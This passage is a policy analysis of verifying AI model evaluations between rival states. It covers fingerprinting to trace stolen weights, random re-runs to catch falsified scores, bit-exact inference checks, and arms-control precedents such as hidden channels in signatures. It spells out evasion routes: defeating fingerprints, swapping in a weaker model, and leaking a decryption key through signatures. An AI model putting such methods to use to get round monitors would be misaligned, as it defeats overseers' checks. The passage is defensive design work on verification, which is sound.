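Fingerprints inside the model seem more durable. The weight pattern in *SELF* (2025) stayed recognisable even after further training had made the model much worse. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based fingerprints weakened in some heavily retrained models, but a new fingerprint stayed almost unchanged. However, the company needs the suspect model's weights or internal values to check for such fingerprints, and State B would be unlikely to hand them over.

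Most of these experiments test ordinary changes to a model, not changes a thief would make to hide the theft. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten planted and natural fingerprints as such a thief might, and completely defeated most of them with little loss to the model's usefulness. *Stemma* (2026), a method that compares models by their replies, explicitly assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

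The best evidence for convincing outsiders comes from Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A model memorizes text from late in its training better than text from early on, and developers normally shuffle the training data, so the order is random. The company can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and compare these probabilities with the training order. If the suspect model is unrelated to the company's, the two will match only by chance, and the company can calculate exactly how likely a given match would be. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this on more than 40 retrained versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a match by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

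This method doesn't require changing the model or keeping anything secret. The company could publish a hash of its training order beforehand, so that nobody could later accuse it of inventing the order. Sometimes text from the suspect model is enough. The company needs a few hundred tokens if it repeats the last part of its training several times with the data reshuffled, and several hundred thousand if it doesn't.

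However, every one of these methods requires a suspect model, or at least something the model wrote. State B could restrict its copy to use inside an intelligence agency, where nobody in State A would see it. If a copy did appear, a match would show whose model it was. Unless the copy sent to State B carried its own mark, the match would not show whether the model leaked from there or hackers stole it from the company's own network.

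Distillation can also copy a model's fingerprint, which makes theft harder to prove. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a fingerprint passed into new models trained on the marked model's replies, even when only 5 per cent of the training examples came from the relevant subject. So if the company already sold access to its model, State B could deny the theft and blame a private firm for distilling it.

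### What people might reveal

State A might also learn of a theft from an informant or an intercepted message. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six ways to verify an AI agreement. They consider intelligence harder for third parties to check, and expect the success of whistleblower programmes to depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. They have in mind violations that use thousands of chips for months, whereas stealing weights from one machine might take a handful of engineers an afternoon.

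*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which a state actively demonstrates that it is complying. To detect theft, State A mostly has to rely on unilateral methods. It might hear of the theft from an agent but be unable to say so without exposing the agent. An innocent State B would also have trouble proving its case, because it couldn't demonstrate that no copy exists.

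### Checking a score by sampling

A false result is a checkable claim that a certain model got a certain score on certain questions. A trusted re-run tests that claim by repeating all or part of the evaluation on hardware the host does not control.

Suppose State B hosts State A's model, which has a true score of 62 per cent and needs 50 per cent to pass. To make it fail, State B has to turn more than 12 per cent of all the items from right to wrong. The evaluator then picks 36 items at random and repeats them. Each has at least a 12 per cent chance of being one that State B corrupted, so the chance that the re-run catches none of them is at most 0.88³⁶, or about 1 per cent.

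A sample of 36 items would be enough whether the test had 500 questions or 50,000. The enclave must send out the mark for every item, with a hash of each reply, before the evaluator draws the sample. If State B knew beforehand which items the evaluator would repeat, it could falsify only the others. The marks must also add up to the reported score, or the fraud would be obvious.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to a different problem. Their proposed device hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later pick records and check whether they match the work the owner declared. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with 96 per cent confidence. The sample has to be this large because a state could hide a useful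 amount of secret work behind a tiny share of false records. To reverse a verdict, a state would have to falsify a larger share of the test results, unless the model was already close to the pass mark. The table shows how the sample grows, still with a pass mark of 50 per cent.

| True score | Share of items the host must corrupt | Random items for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 12% | 36 |
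| 55% | 5% | 90 |
| 51% | 1% | About 460 |
| 50.1% | 0.1% | About 4,600 |

If the score is as close as 51 per cent, the evaluator might as well repeat the whole test, because the verdict would be unreliable even without cheating.

Cankaya's system overview borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, a cheat who wants to stay hidden and who gives up when the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain. With a 99 per cent chance of detection, even a moderate penalty may be enough to deter State B from falsifying a score. The penalty for theft would have to be enormous, because the chance of detecting it is so small.

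### When the owner disputes a failure

The company in State A would probably suspect a false fail at once, because it has the weights and has tested the model at home. But its own tests use different questions, and it profits if the model passes, so other governments have no reason to take its word.

The evaluator could show the company the 36 sampled questions. They would then be useless for later tests, but they are a small part of a large pool. The company could rerun them on its own computers and know for certain whether State B had cheated. To convince others, it could add a zero-knowledge proof that the replies came from the model it had committed to before the test. At 1,000 tokens per reply, the proof would have to cover 36,000 tokens, which would take about seven hours on one GPU and cost about $18, based on estimates for Sable's proofs with a trillion-weight model. The enclave would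 also have to run the same whole-number version of the model that the proof uses.

Without a proof, the two sides would have to rerun the test items on a machine they both trust, such as the mutually verified data centre Harack and colleagues propose. The company would then have to send its weights out a second time.

### When the host clears its own model

The same arithmetic applies if State B falsifies a pass for its own model, but the evaluator doesn't have the weights, so it can't re-run the test. If the score looks plausible, nobody in State A will notice. The company in State B knows the result is false but has no reason to reveal it.

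An agreement could require the company to deposit an encrypted copy of the weights before the test, release it for a re-run on demand, and accept a failing result if it refuses. Then State B would have to worry about theft. A re-run would expose a forged score or altered replies, but not a substituted model. If the company had loaded a weaker model into the enclave and deposited a copy of that model, the re-run would confirm the score.

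The evaluator could look for a substitution after the release. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by other researchers that judges whether two sources are the same model using only samples of their text. The evaluator could use it to compare replies from the enclave with those of the released model, without the weights of either. But the company might recognise the evaluator's questions and answer them with the weaker model, and ordinary updates made since the evaluation would also produce differences. By the time of this comparison, the public would already be using the model. The finding could still get it withdrawn, but that would do little good if the weights were public.

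### Replies that change from run to run

The sampling rule assumes that an honest re-run gives the same result as the original, which is not always true. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was asked the same question 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and gave 80 different replies.

Suppose that 5 per cent of items switch between right and wrong by chance. If the evaluator repeated 36 items from an honest test, it would find at least one disagreement 84 per cent of the time. It would therefore have to set a limit on disagreements and repeat more items. If it repeated 180 items, five times as many, and raised an alarm at 17 disagreements, an honest host would trigger the alarm about 1 per cent of the time, and the host that corrupted 12 per cent of items would trigger it about 99 per cent of the time.

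Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking the recorded reply instead of generating a new one. Rinberg and colleagues do the same to find hidden weights. When a trusted machine with the same seed would have chosen a different token, the method measures how far the recorded token was from being chosen. Rounding differences cause small gaps, while text from another source causes large ones. So the evaluator no longer counts an item as suspicious merely because a second run might have produced a different reply.

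The tests used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, and each model generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 300 tokens were enough to tell that a host had rounded the weights to four bits. When the tests allowed for honest differences between types of GPU, however, the standard version of the method missed two small changes to the largest model: a slightly more random choice of words, and a bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens at 1 per cent of positions. With the same hardware on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. Changes this small probably wouldn't move a score by 12 points, so State B couldn't use them to produce a false verdict.

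Other methods compare the model's internal values and need only a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues warn that matching values show only that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. State B could write wrong answers itself, run them through the genuine model and record the correct internal values. A check on evaluations therefore also has to test whether the model chose the words. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a run with an ideal run at full precision. Rounding errors in an honest run follow a stable pattern, and a substituted model deviates more.

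Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the variation between runs isn't random. The result depends on the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the work is divided between chips, the software versions, and how many requests the machine handles together at each step. If the operator records all five, a second run under the same conditions usually gives the same numbers, down to the last bit. The exception was certain software for models with weights rounded to whole numbers, where the order of additions varies from run to run.

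Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one part of a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A trusted re-run might therefore not need the same GPUs as the host, so the two states would have more choice about where to do it. Cankaya's program doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. But repeated runs of several such models on the same GPUs did give identical results.

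All these checks on replies and internal values need the model's weights, so they help State A contest a false fail much more than they help it uncover a false pass.

### Fault, bug or sabotage

A failed check shows that a result is wrong, but not that State B cheated. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks. They also report that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's use of software tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. Rinberg and colleagues say that their detector flags bugs as well as attempted theft, and that the systems needed to detect each are nearly identical.

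Cankaya's system overview explains that a mismatch could come from cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, or an error in the checking software. The checks deter less if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement. Even with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 evaluations.

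A second random sample removes most alarms that are due to chance, but a software bug will produce the same error again. To check for a bug, the two states could run the same software and weights on a third machine. If the error reappears there, the software is probably at fault. If it doesn't, the cause is either a fault in State B's machine or tampering by State B, and these are hard to tell apart. Damaged hardware usually makes a good model perform worse, so an innocent fault during a test of State A's model would look just like a false fail.

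Some failures are harder to excuse. In Cankaya's design, the machine's operator stores the original records and the other side holds only their hashes. If the operator can't produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the check outright. If it produces the record but a re-run gives a different output, an investigation follows. Cankaya leaves most details of the investigation to the negotiators, but wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. Cankaya also wants them to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice.

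If a score is disputed, the two states can cancel the result and repeat the test elsewhere before they settle who was to blame. They can also stop using a host whose results they have to cancel too often. After a suspected theft there is no result to cancel, so State A can only decide whether to send the next model.

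## How arms control dealt with leaks and false readings

Nuclear inspectors faced much the same two problems for decades before anyone proposed testing AI models in enclaves. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States considered a promise to disarm empty unless it could be checked, while the Soviet Union considered checks on military activities without disarmament tantamount to espionage. The conflict is sharpest when inspectors examine a warhead. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, call this a paradox, because the inspectors must be confident that the warhead is genuine while learning nothing else about it.

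### Certification and authentication

Suppose inspectors want to measure the radiation from a sealed container to find out whether it holds a warhead. The inspected state, which arms-control specialists call the host, worries that the instrument will reveal details of the warhead's design. Certification is the host's assurance that the instrument leaks no secrets. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the instrument to show a warhead where there is none. Authentication is their assurance that the reading is true.

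Certification corresponds to the confidentiality of an enclave, and authentication to its integrity. Either is easy to achieve by giving up the other. A host that examines the instrument alone can alter it, and inspectors who keep the instrument to themselves can hide a recorder in it. Neither side wants the other to be the last to handle the instrument, but when State B houses an evaluation machine, State B is always the last to handle it.

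### Sensors on a rival's soil

In the late 1970s, governments were negotiating tighter limits on underground nuclear tests. The ground shaking from small explosions is easier to detect from nearby, so each side had reason to want seismic sensors on the other's territory. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, fielded an unattended station called the National Seismic Station in less than 18 months, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*.

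The host could cut the station's cable and send data from a quiet day instead. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on this problem in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He assumes that the host and the monitor (the state that relies on the data) distrust each other and that both may cheat by forging data, altering it or resending old data.

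Encryption could guard against falsified data, but the host couldn't then tell whether the foreign station on its soil was sending seismic data or intelligence it had gathered. The station can instead send the data in readable form, followed by a check value computed from the data and a secret key. The host can read everything, but it can't produce the right check value for altered data.

If the monitor has the same key, however, it can forge data too. It could invent an explosion and accuse the host, and no other government could tell who was lying. Simmons's solution was to chain two or more authentication channels, with each party contributing its own. A forger would need every party's cooperation, so each party has to trust only the channel it supplied, and an outside arbiter can rely on the result. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons considered this a complete technical solution.

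Public-key signatures like those on attestation reports are convenient when many states have to check the same data. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended them for the global network that monitors for nuclear tests.

An enclave's attestation report usually depends on a single chip maker's key. Under Simmons's principle, the score would carry signatures from two chips, one supplied by each state, so State B couldn't forge a result with a stolen Intel key alone. But Simmons assumed that the measuring system had not been tampered with and dealt only with manipulation of the data. Two signatures would not help if State B altered the computation before either chip signed.

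The keys also have to stay secret while they are on the host's territory. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes later Sandia designs for door switches, motion detectors and cameras. Each device signs its data at the source and sits in an enclosure that destroys the key if it detects tampering. The device also numbers its messages, so a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence. Numbering would also help against selective stopping. If each evaluation run carried a number from a counter that State B couldn't reset, State A would notice any runs it never received.

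### Messages hidden in signatures

A readable message can still hide information in its signature. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them. The Soviet Union would accept the count only if each message carried a signature that the United States couldn't forge.

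ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) gives more detail, based on an earlier account by Simmons. Each silo would have a sealed unit with sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviet Union. The unit would report "missile" or "no missile", and the Soviet Union would check that no more than 100 silos reported a missile. Simmons realised that the module could also encode the silo's location in its signature.

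This is possible because many signature schemes use a random number, so the same message has many valid signatures. A module could try different random numbers until the signature ended in ten binary digits that identified the silo. Ten digits are enough to distinguish 1,000 silos, and finding a match would take about 1,000 attempts. If the module also scrambled the digits with a secret key, the Americans would see an ordinary, valid signature.

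Simmons called this a subliminal channel, and wrote in 1985 that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher. But hidden messages weaken the signature's protection against forgery. If a check value has *r* bits and *l* of them carry a hidden message, only *r* − *l* bits protect against forgery. A random guess at a 20-bit check value succeeds about one time in a million. If ten of those bits carry the silo's number, it succeeds about one time in 1,000.

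The history is somewhat uncertain. ScienceBlogs reports that Simmons no longer understood some of his original notes when he wrote his account, and that a reader doubted the arms treaty in the story limited Minuteman missiles and suspected Simmons had confused them with the later MX missile. The US National Security Agency thought his attack would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never adopted the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

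Hiding data in digital signatures is a well-established attack. Simmons wrote in 1998 that early channels of this kind carried only a couple of bits, while popular signature schemes could by then hide a couple of hundred in each signature. At that rate, two signed evaluation results could leak the 256-bit key that decrypts a model's weights. A limit on the size of the results must therefore cover signatures as well as scores, at least if a rival's engineers wrote the signing software or built the chip. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per message would close this particular channel.

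Cankaya and colleagues apply the same lesson to the device they propose for recording a data centre's traffic. The device rewrites the parts of network messages where a sender could hide information, using random numbers that both sides generate together. A passive splitter in the optical cable also lets the data centre's operator see every bit that goes to the inspectors, much as the host could read everything Simmons's sensors sent.

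### Information barriers

The sensors measured tremors, which weren't secret, but measuring a warhead's radiation can reveal its design. Inspectors therefore proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed. An enclave that releases only a pass or fail would work much the same way.

*Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010) describes two prototypes of a measuring device that Britain and Norway built from a joint design, one in each country. A germanium detector records gamma radiation, and an electronic unit checks whether the radiation's energies match those of the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the measurements.

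An information barrier gives the host strong protection, but inspectors who see only a green light have little evidence to check if they suspect a trick. Britain and Norway considered joint design essential for this reason. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder to certify and authenticate.

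### The UK-Norway exercises

In June 2009 Britain and Norway tried out the barrier in a mock inspection in Norway. Only Britain had nuclear weapons, and the treaty against their spread forbade it to share weapon secrets, so the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs. British inspectors played visitors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, and watched the dismantling of one mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

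The hosts searched the inspectors with metal detectors, covered sensitive objects, and handed out numbered notepads that they collected and read afterwards. They supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and their own staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors used seals and cameras to check that nobody had swapped or removed parts overnight. To keep the hosts from replacing a seal unnoticed, the inspectors covered it with glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern, and compared it with a later photograph.

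The information barrier gave a green light all four times. The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the declared object from start to finish, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, despite what the report calls obvious weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times there were so many inspectors that some could have made measurements unsupervised. The hosts also had several opportunities to divert material or fake a reading.

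The exercise also left authentication largely untested. The players pretended that the inspectors had authenticated the equipment and that the hosts had certified it, although the barrier project did some separate work on the problem. Britain and Norway are friendly states, and nobody had a real secret to steal or a real treaty to break. The exercise is therefore better evidence that the procedures are workable than that they would stop a determined cheat.

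None of the measurements could show that the object was an Odin bomb. The barrier confirmed only that the declared radioactive material was present. The report calls this the initialisation problem. Inspectors can track an object perfectly without knowing whether it was the right object to begin with. The same problem could let the host of an AI evaluation substitute a weaker model. The inspectors asked for documents about the bomb's history, but according to the report, these are of limited value unless measurements support them. Records of a model's training would also need independent evidence to support them.

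Britain and Norway continued to develop the barrier. From 2013 they also ran student exercises with participants from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's 2015 report. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) concluded that such barriers and inspection procedures offered a path forward, though difficult problems remained.

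### Picking an instrument at random

Arms-control specialists have another way to handle an instrument that neither side trusts. The host builds several identical copies, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others away to dismantle.

Suppose the host supplies ten instruments, of which the inspectors use one and dismantle five. If the host rigs one, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors will use it. If it rigs two, the chance that the inspectors use one and don't dismantle the other is about 9 per cent, so rigging more doesn't help. If it rigs all ten, the inspectors are certain to find out. The method also works with the inspectors supplying the instruments and the host choosing.

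The British and Norwegian prototypes had replaceable modules for a similar purpose. The inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before use, then examine the one it had removed. After use, they could examine everything except the data-processing module, presumably because it had handled the secret measurements.

For an AI evaluation, State A could ship ten identical servers. State B would pick one at random to run the test and open others to look for spying equipment. This would ease State B's fear of using a sealed server from its rival, but it wouldn't protect the weights. Random selection reveals only tampering that happened before the choice, and State B could attach an interposer to the chosen server afterwards.

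Modern processors are also much harder to inspect than a box of standard parts. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary, who might, for example, alter the impurities in the silicon. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design as an open research problem. Comparing chips wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the manufacturer had put in all of them.

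Developing the equipment together would make it easier to inspect. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* quotes the argument that people who helped design an instrument know what it should look like when it arrives. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

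### Comparing warheads without recording them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that avoids recording the secret in the first place. It compares a test item with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine:

1. The host prepares two sets of neutron detectors that form bubbles when neutrons hit them. It secretly loads both with a "negative" of the reference warhead, with more bubbles wherever the warhead lets fewer neutrons through.
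2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test item.
3. A source fires neutrons through both objects, adding bubbles to the detectors.
4. If the items match, the new bubbles exactly fill in the negative. Every detector ends up with about the same number, and the inspectors see a blank picture.

A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors with a negative of the fake. But half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the real warhead, and the picture wouldn't be blank. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. A cheating host would pass all five rounds about one time in 32.

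In computer simulations in 2014, the test could detect missing material while revealing zero information. A Princeton team later showed that it could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. Sandia's method CONFIDANTE uses an image and an anti-image that cancel each other out, so the host doesn't have to load a secret into the detector. According to GlobalSpec, researchers showed that CONFIDANTE was feasible using two identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres.

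These tests show that two objects match, but inspectors still need a reference they know is genuine. They might take one from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. Similarly, an evaluator could use the deployed version of a published or widely used AI model as the reference, but no such version exists before release.

### Whose secret, and in whose custody

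Owners can protect a secret most easily in their own building. The table shows who owned the main secret in each arms-control case and who physically controlled it, with two of the AI cases for comparison.

| Case | Main secret | Owner | Who controls it physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead inspection | Warhead design | Host | Host |
| Missile count | Which silos hold missiles | Host | Host |
| Seismic station | Key that signs the data | Monitor | Host |
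| State B hosts its own model | Weights | State B | State B |
| State B hosts State A's model | Weights | State A | State B |

Warhead inspection resembles a test in which State B hosts its own model. The inspectors mainly need to know that the reading is true and the object is genuine.

The comparison is much weaker when State B hosts State A's model. Torland could search visitors, read their notes and choose the equipment because it owned both the secret and the building. State A would own the secret but not the building, so State B would decide who could enter and what they could carry.

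Arms-control regimes seem never to have put one state's warhead in a rival's custody. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that past negotiations had dealt with missiles, bombers and submarines but had not yet addressed how to verify warheads themselves. Britain and the United States were able to share real secrets while testing verification methods, but they are allies, and a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified weapons information (US Department of Energy, 2017).

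The signing key in a seismic station is the closest precedent, because it belonged to the monitor and sat on the host's soil. A host that stole the key could have forged data, much as stealing secret test questions could help State B pass falsely. But the key had no value outside the monitoring system, and a small device could destroy it if somebody opened the case.

Somebody with a complete measurement of a warhead would know more about its design but would still need plutonium, factories and skilled workers to build one. By contrast, once State B has read all of a model's weights, it needs only chips to run the model.

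Small leaks are more dangerous for a warhead than for a model. A few numbers about a warhead, such as the mass and grade of its plutonium, may be sensitive, and the UK-Norway report warns that facts which are harmless separately may become sensitive together. A few numbers from a model's weights are useless, so a strict limit on output protects the weights better than it protects a warhead design. The exception is the key that decrypts the weights, which is short enough to leak in a small output.

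## Which threat should govern the design

Inspectors can check a warhead while it stays in its owner's custody, but an AI evaluation may put State A's weights in State B's building. Some defences against theft there also make the score harder to check, so the designers have to decide whether theft or falsification matters more.

The case for putting theft first rests on four claims. State A can't take back a stolen copy of its model, and it probably won't notice the theft. Owners who fear theft will refuse to take part. After State B breaks the chip, State A can still check a score but can no longer protect the weights.

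### Undoing the damage

State A can cancel a false score and ask for another test, whereas it can't recall stolen weights.

But a false result does harm when people act on it, and they can't always undo what they did. Suppose State B's company releases a dangerous model after a false pass. If the model runs on the company's own servers, State B's government can order the company to switch it off, but that won't undo an attack somebody has already carried out with it. If the company has published the weights, State A has no better chance of recovering them than of recovering a stolen model. A false fail does less lasting harm, because the company in State A can release its model once the evaluator corrects the score.

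An agreement can delay the harm from a false result. If a company had to wait 30 days after its model passed before releasing it, the evaluator could use that time to look for signs of falsification. A waiting period does not protect against theft, because State B has the weights as soon as the copy is complete.

A theft would also weaken the agreement's other checks. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to detect very large computations, such as training a leading model, and may not detect someone running such a model on a small scale. With a stolen copy, State B could skip the training that inspectors might have noticed and run the model on a few machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring a deployed model by keeping its weights inside one closely watched data centre, which works only if no copy exists elsewhere.

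Theft of its weights could also deprive State A of its main alternative to an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. It could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws. If State A learned that it had relied on false results, it could leave the agreement and return to such a policy, but a theft would already have cut the lead that the policy depends on. This argument matters mostly to the state that is ahead, since a state whose best models trail its rival's by several months has less to lose.

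### Noticing the damage

State B can copy the weights without changing anything that State A sees. But to turn a clear pass into a fail, it has to corrupt so many answers that re-running a few dozen random questions will almost certainly expose the tampering.

However, State A needs the weights to re-run a test. If the model belongs to a company in State B that doesn't have to provide a copy, State A is about as unlikely to notice a false pass as it is to notice a theft.

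Baker and colleagues suggest backup evaluations on separate, physically secured chips, perhaps with different questions. New questions would help if State B had stolen the first set, but scores on two sets of questions usually differ by chance even without tampering. If a model answers 60 per cent of such questions correctly, its scores on two tests of 500 questions each will differ by more than 8 points about one time in 100. A backup test with new questions would therefore detect large falsifications but miss small ones.

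Baker and colleagues also point out that a state that plans to cheat will choose the violation it is least likely to get caught at, so a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest part. They are discussing the parts of an agreement on AI development, but the reasoning also applies to a single machine. When State B hosts State A's model, the weak point is the weights, so raising the chance of catching a false score from 99 to 99.9 per cent would achieve very little. When State B hosts its own model, the weak point is confirming that State B has loaded the real one, and more re-runs wouldn't help with that.

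### Getting owners to take part

If State A expects State B to steal its model, it won't send the model, and there will be no result to falsify. Some history supports this argument. Baker and colleagues write that it has been politically crucial for international verification to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. A leak of a leading model's weights could be both. Harack and colleagues write that the central political challenge for some AI agreements is a trade-off in which states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

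Writers in the United States and China treat the protection of secrets as a condition for verification. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says that competition limits what states and companies are willing to reveal. It recommends methods that would let the two countries check each other's compliance without giving up secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong wants records that outsiders can check and points to cryptography that proves what happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

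Sending weights abroad also resembles agreements in which one state gives another knowledge or resources. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main limit on such agreements, even with better verification. The sending state has to find that risk tolerable. An enclave is supposed to keep an evaluation from becoming such a transfer. A government that doubts the enclave would probably judge the evaluation as it would judge giving the model away.

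But the owner can avoid the problem by keeping the model on its own premises. In the approach described in Lawfare, the party with the private data runs the agreed code and shows the other side a result it can verify. Google did much the same in the 2026 pilot. An owner who fears theft may therefore reject a location and still agree to the evaluation.

Fear of falsification could also prevent an arrangement. If State A thinks that State B can forge results in its own data centre, State A has little reason to base any decision on them. Nobody knows whether fear of theft or fear of falsification would end more negotiations.

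### After State B has the key

State B could use one stolen attestation key both to obtain the weights and to sign a false score. Better chips would reduce both risks, so it might seem pointless to ask which threat should govern the design.

Better chips may be a long way off. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security technology. They also estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but an evaluation needs only a few machines, so price would hardly matter if a secure chip existed. The two states would still have to convince themselves that the chip was secure. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (a TEE is an enclave) identifies hardware auditability, meaning whether outsiders can check what a chip really does, as the biggest problem.

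The states should therefore plan for the loss of the key, and ask which defences would still work.

| Defence | Threat | If State B has the key |
|---|---|---|
| The weights never leave State A | Theft | Works |
| The company sends the weights only to an enclave with a valid report | Theft | Fails |
| The agreement caps the size of the results | Theft | Fails in State B's building |
| The evaluator repeats random questions on a trusted machine | Falsification | Works |
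| The host supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the score | Falsification | Works |
| Chips from both states sign the score | Falsification | Stops a forged report, but not altered memory |
| The company plants questions with known answers | Falsification | Fails, because State B can see which questions are planted |

State A can check a score in several ways without trusting the chip. The table lists only one way to protect the weights that doesn't depend on the chip, which is for State A to keep them on its own territory.

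At home, the company can also use physical limits. As MIRI points out, a network cable can't carry more data than its bandwidth allows. If the company's evaluation machine connects to the outside world only through a 100-kilobit-per-second line, the replies to a test of ten million tokens would take about half an hour to send, while a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years. This wouldn't work in State B's data centre, because State B could plug in a faster cable.

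### Comparing expected losses

How much each threat matters also depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and nobody knows either. The numbers below are made up to show what the answer depends on.

Suppose State B has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights in each evaluation, and State A would lose 100 units from a theft. The expected loss from theft is 5 units. Suppose State B also has a 20 per cent chance of producing a false result, and State A would lose 500 units if anyone relied on it. The expected loss from false results is 100 units, or 1 unit if re-runs catch 99 per cent of them before anyone relies on them.

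| Assumption | Expected loss from theft | Expected loss from falsification |
|---|---|---|
| No re-runs | 5 | 100 |
| Re-runs catch 95% of false results | 5 | 5 |
| Re-runs catch 99% | 5 | 1 |
| Re-runs catch 99%, but each caught case still costs 30 | 5 | About 7 |
| Re-runs catch 99%, and the company sends an older model, which costs it only 10 if stolen | 0.5 | 1 |

With these numbers, theft is the larger risk only if re-runs catch more than 95 per cent of false results. Even a caught fraud can do harm, because the two states may argue for months about whether State B cheated or its machine was faulty, and the company can't release its model in the meantime. If that delay did 30 units of harm, falsification would again be the larger risk.

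The loss from theft could also be smaller than it looks. If State B had an 80 per cent chance of getting the same weights from the company's own network, the evaluation would add only 1 unit to the expected loss. But a model that is too dangerous to release might do as much harm in State B's hands as it would if released after a false pass. The loss from theft would then be about 500 instead of 100, and the expected loss would be about 25.

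State A would also seldom face weight theft and the worst false result on the same machine, because they arise in different evaluations. Its weights are at risk when State B hosts State A's model, whereas the worst false result is a false pass for State B's own model.

If State B hosts State A's model, the likely fraud is a false fail. If State A lost 50 units from a false fail, its expected loss would be 10 without re-runs and 0.1 with them, compared with 5 from theft. The company has the weights and can re-run the tests at home, so theft is clearly the larger risk.

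If State B hosts its own model, State A has no weights to lose, so its expected loss from theft is zero. Its expected loss from falsification is 100 unless it can arrange a re-run. Which threat is worse for State A therefore depends more on whose model is in the machine than on the exact numbers.

### Where the defences conflict

More re-run sites make falsification harder and theft easier. Even a re-run of 36 questions requires all of the weights, so checking a small sample saves computing time without reducing the risk of theft. If each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the weights, then in the example with a false pass worth 500, adding one re-run site cuts the loss from falsification from 100 to 1 and raises the loss from theft from 5 to almost 10. A second would cut the loss from falsification by less than 1 more and raise the loss from theft by more than 4, so only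 the first is worth adding. A re-run at the owner's site, with proof that it used the right model, would avoid the trade-off.

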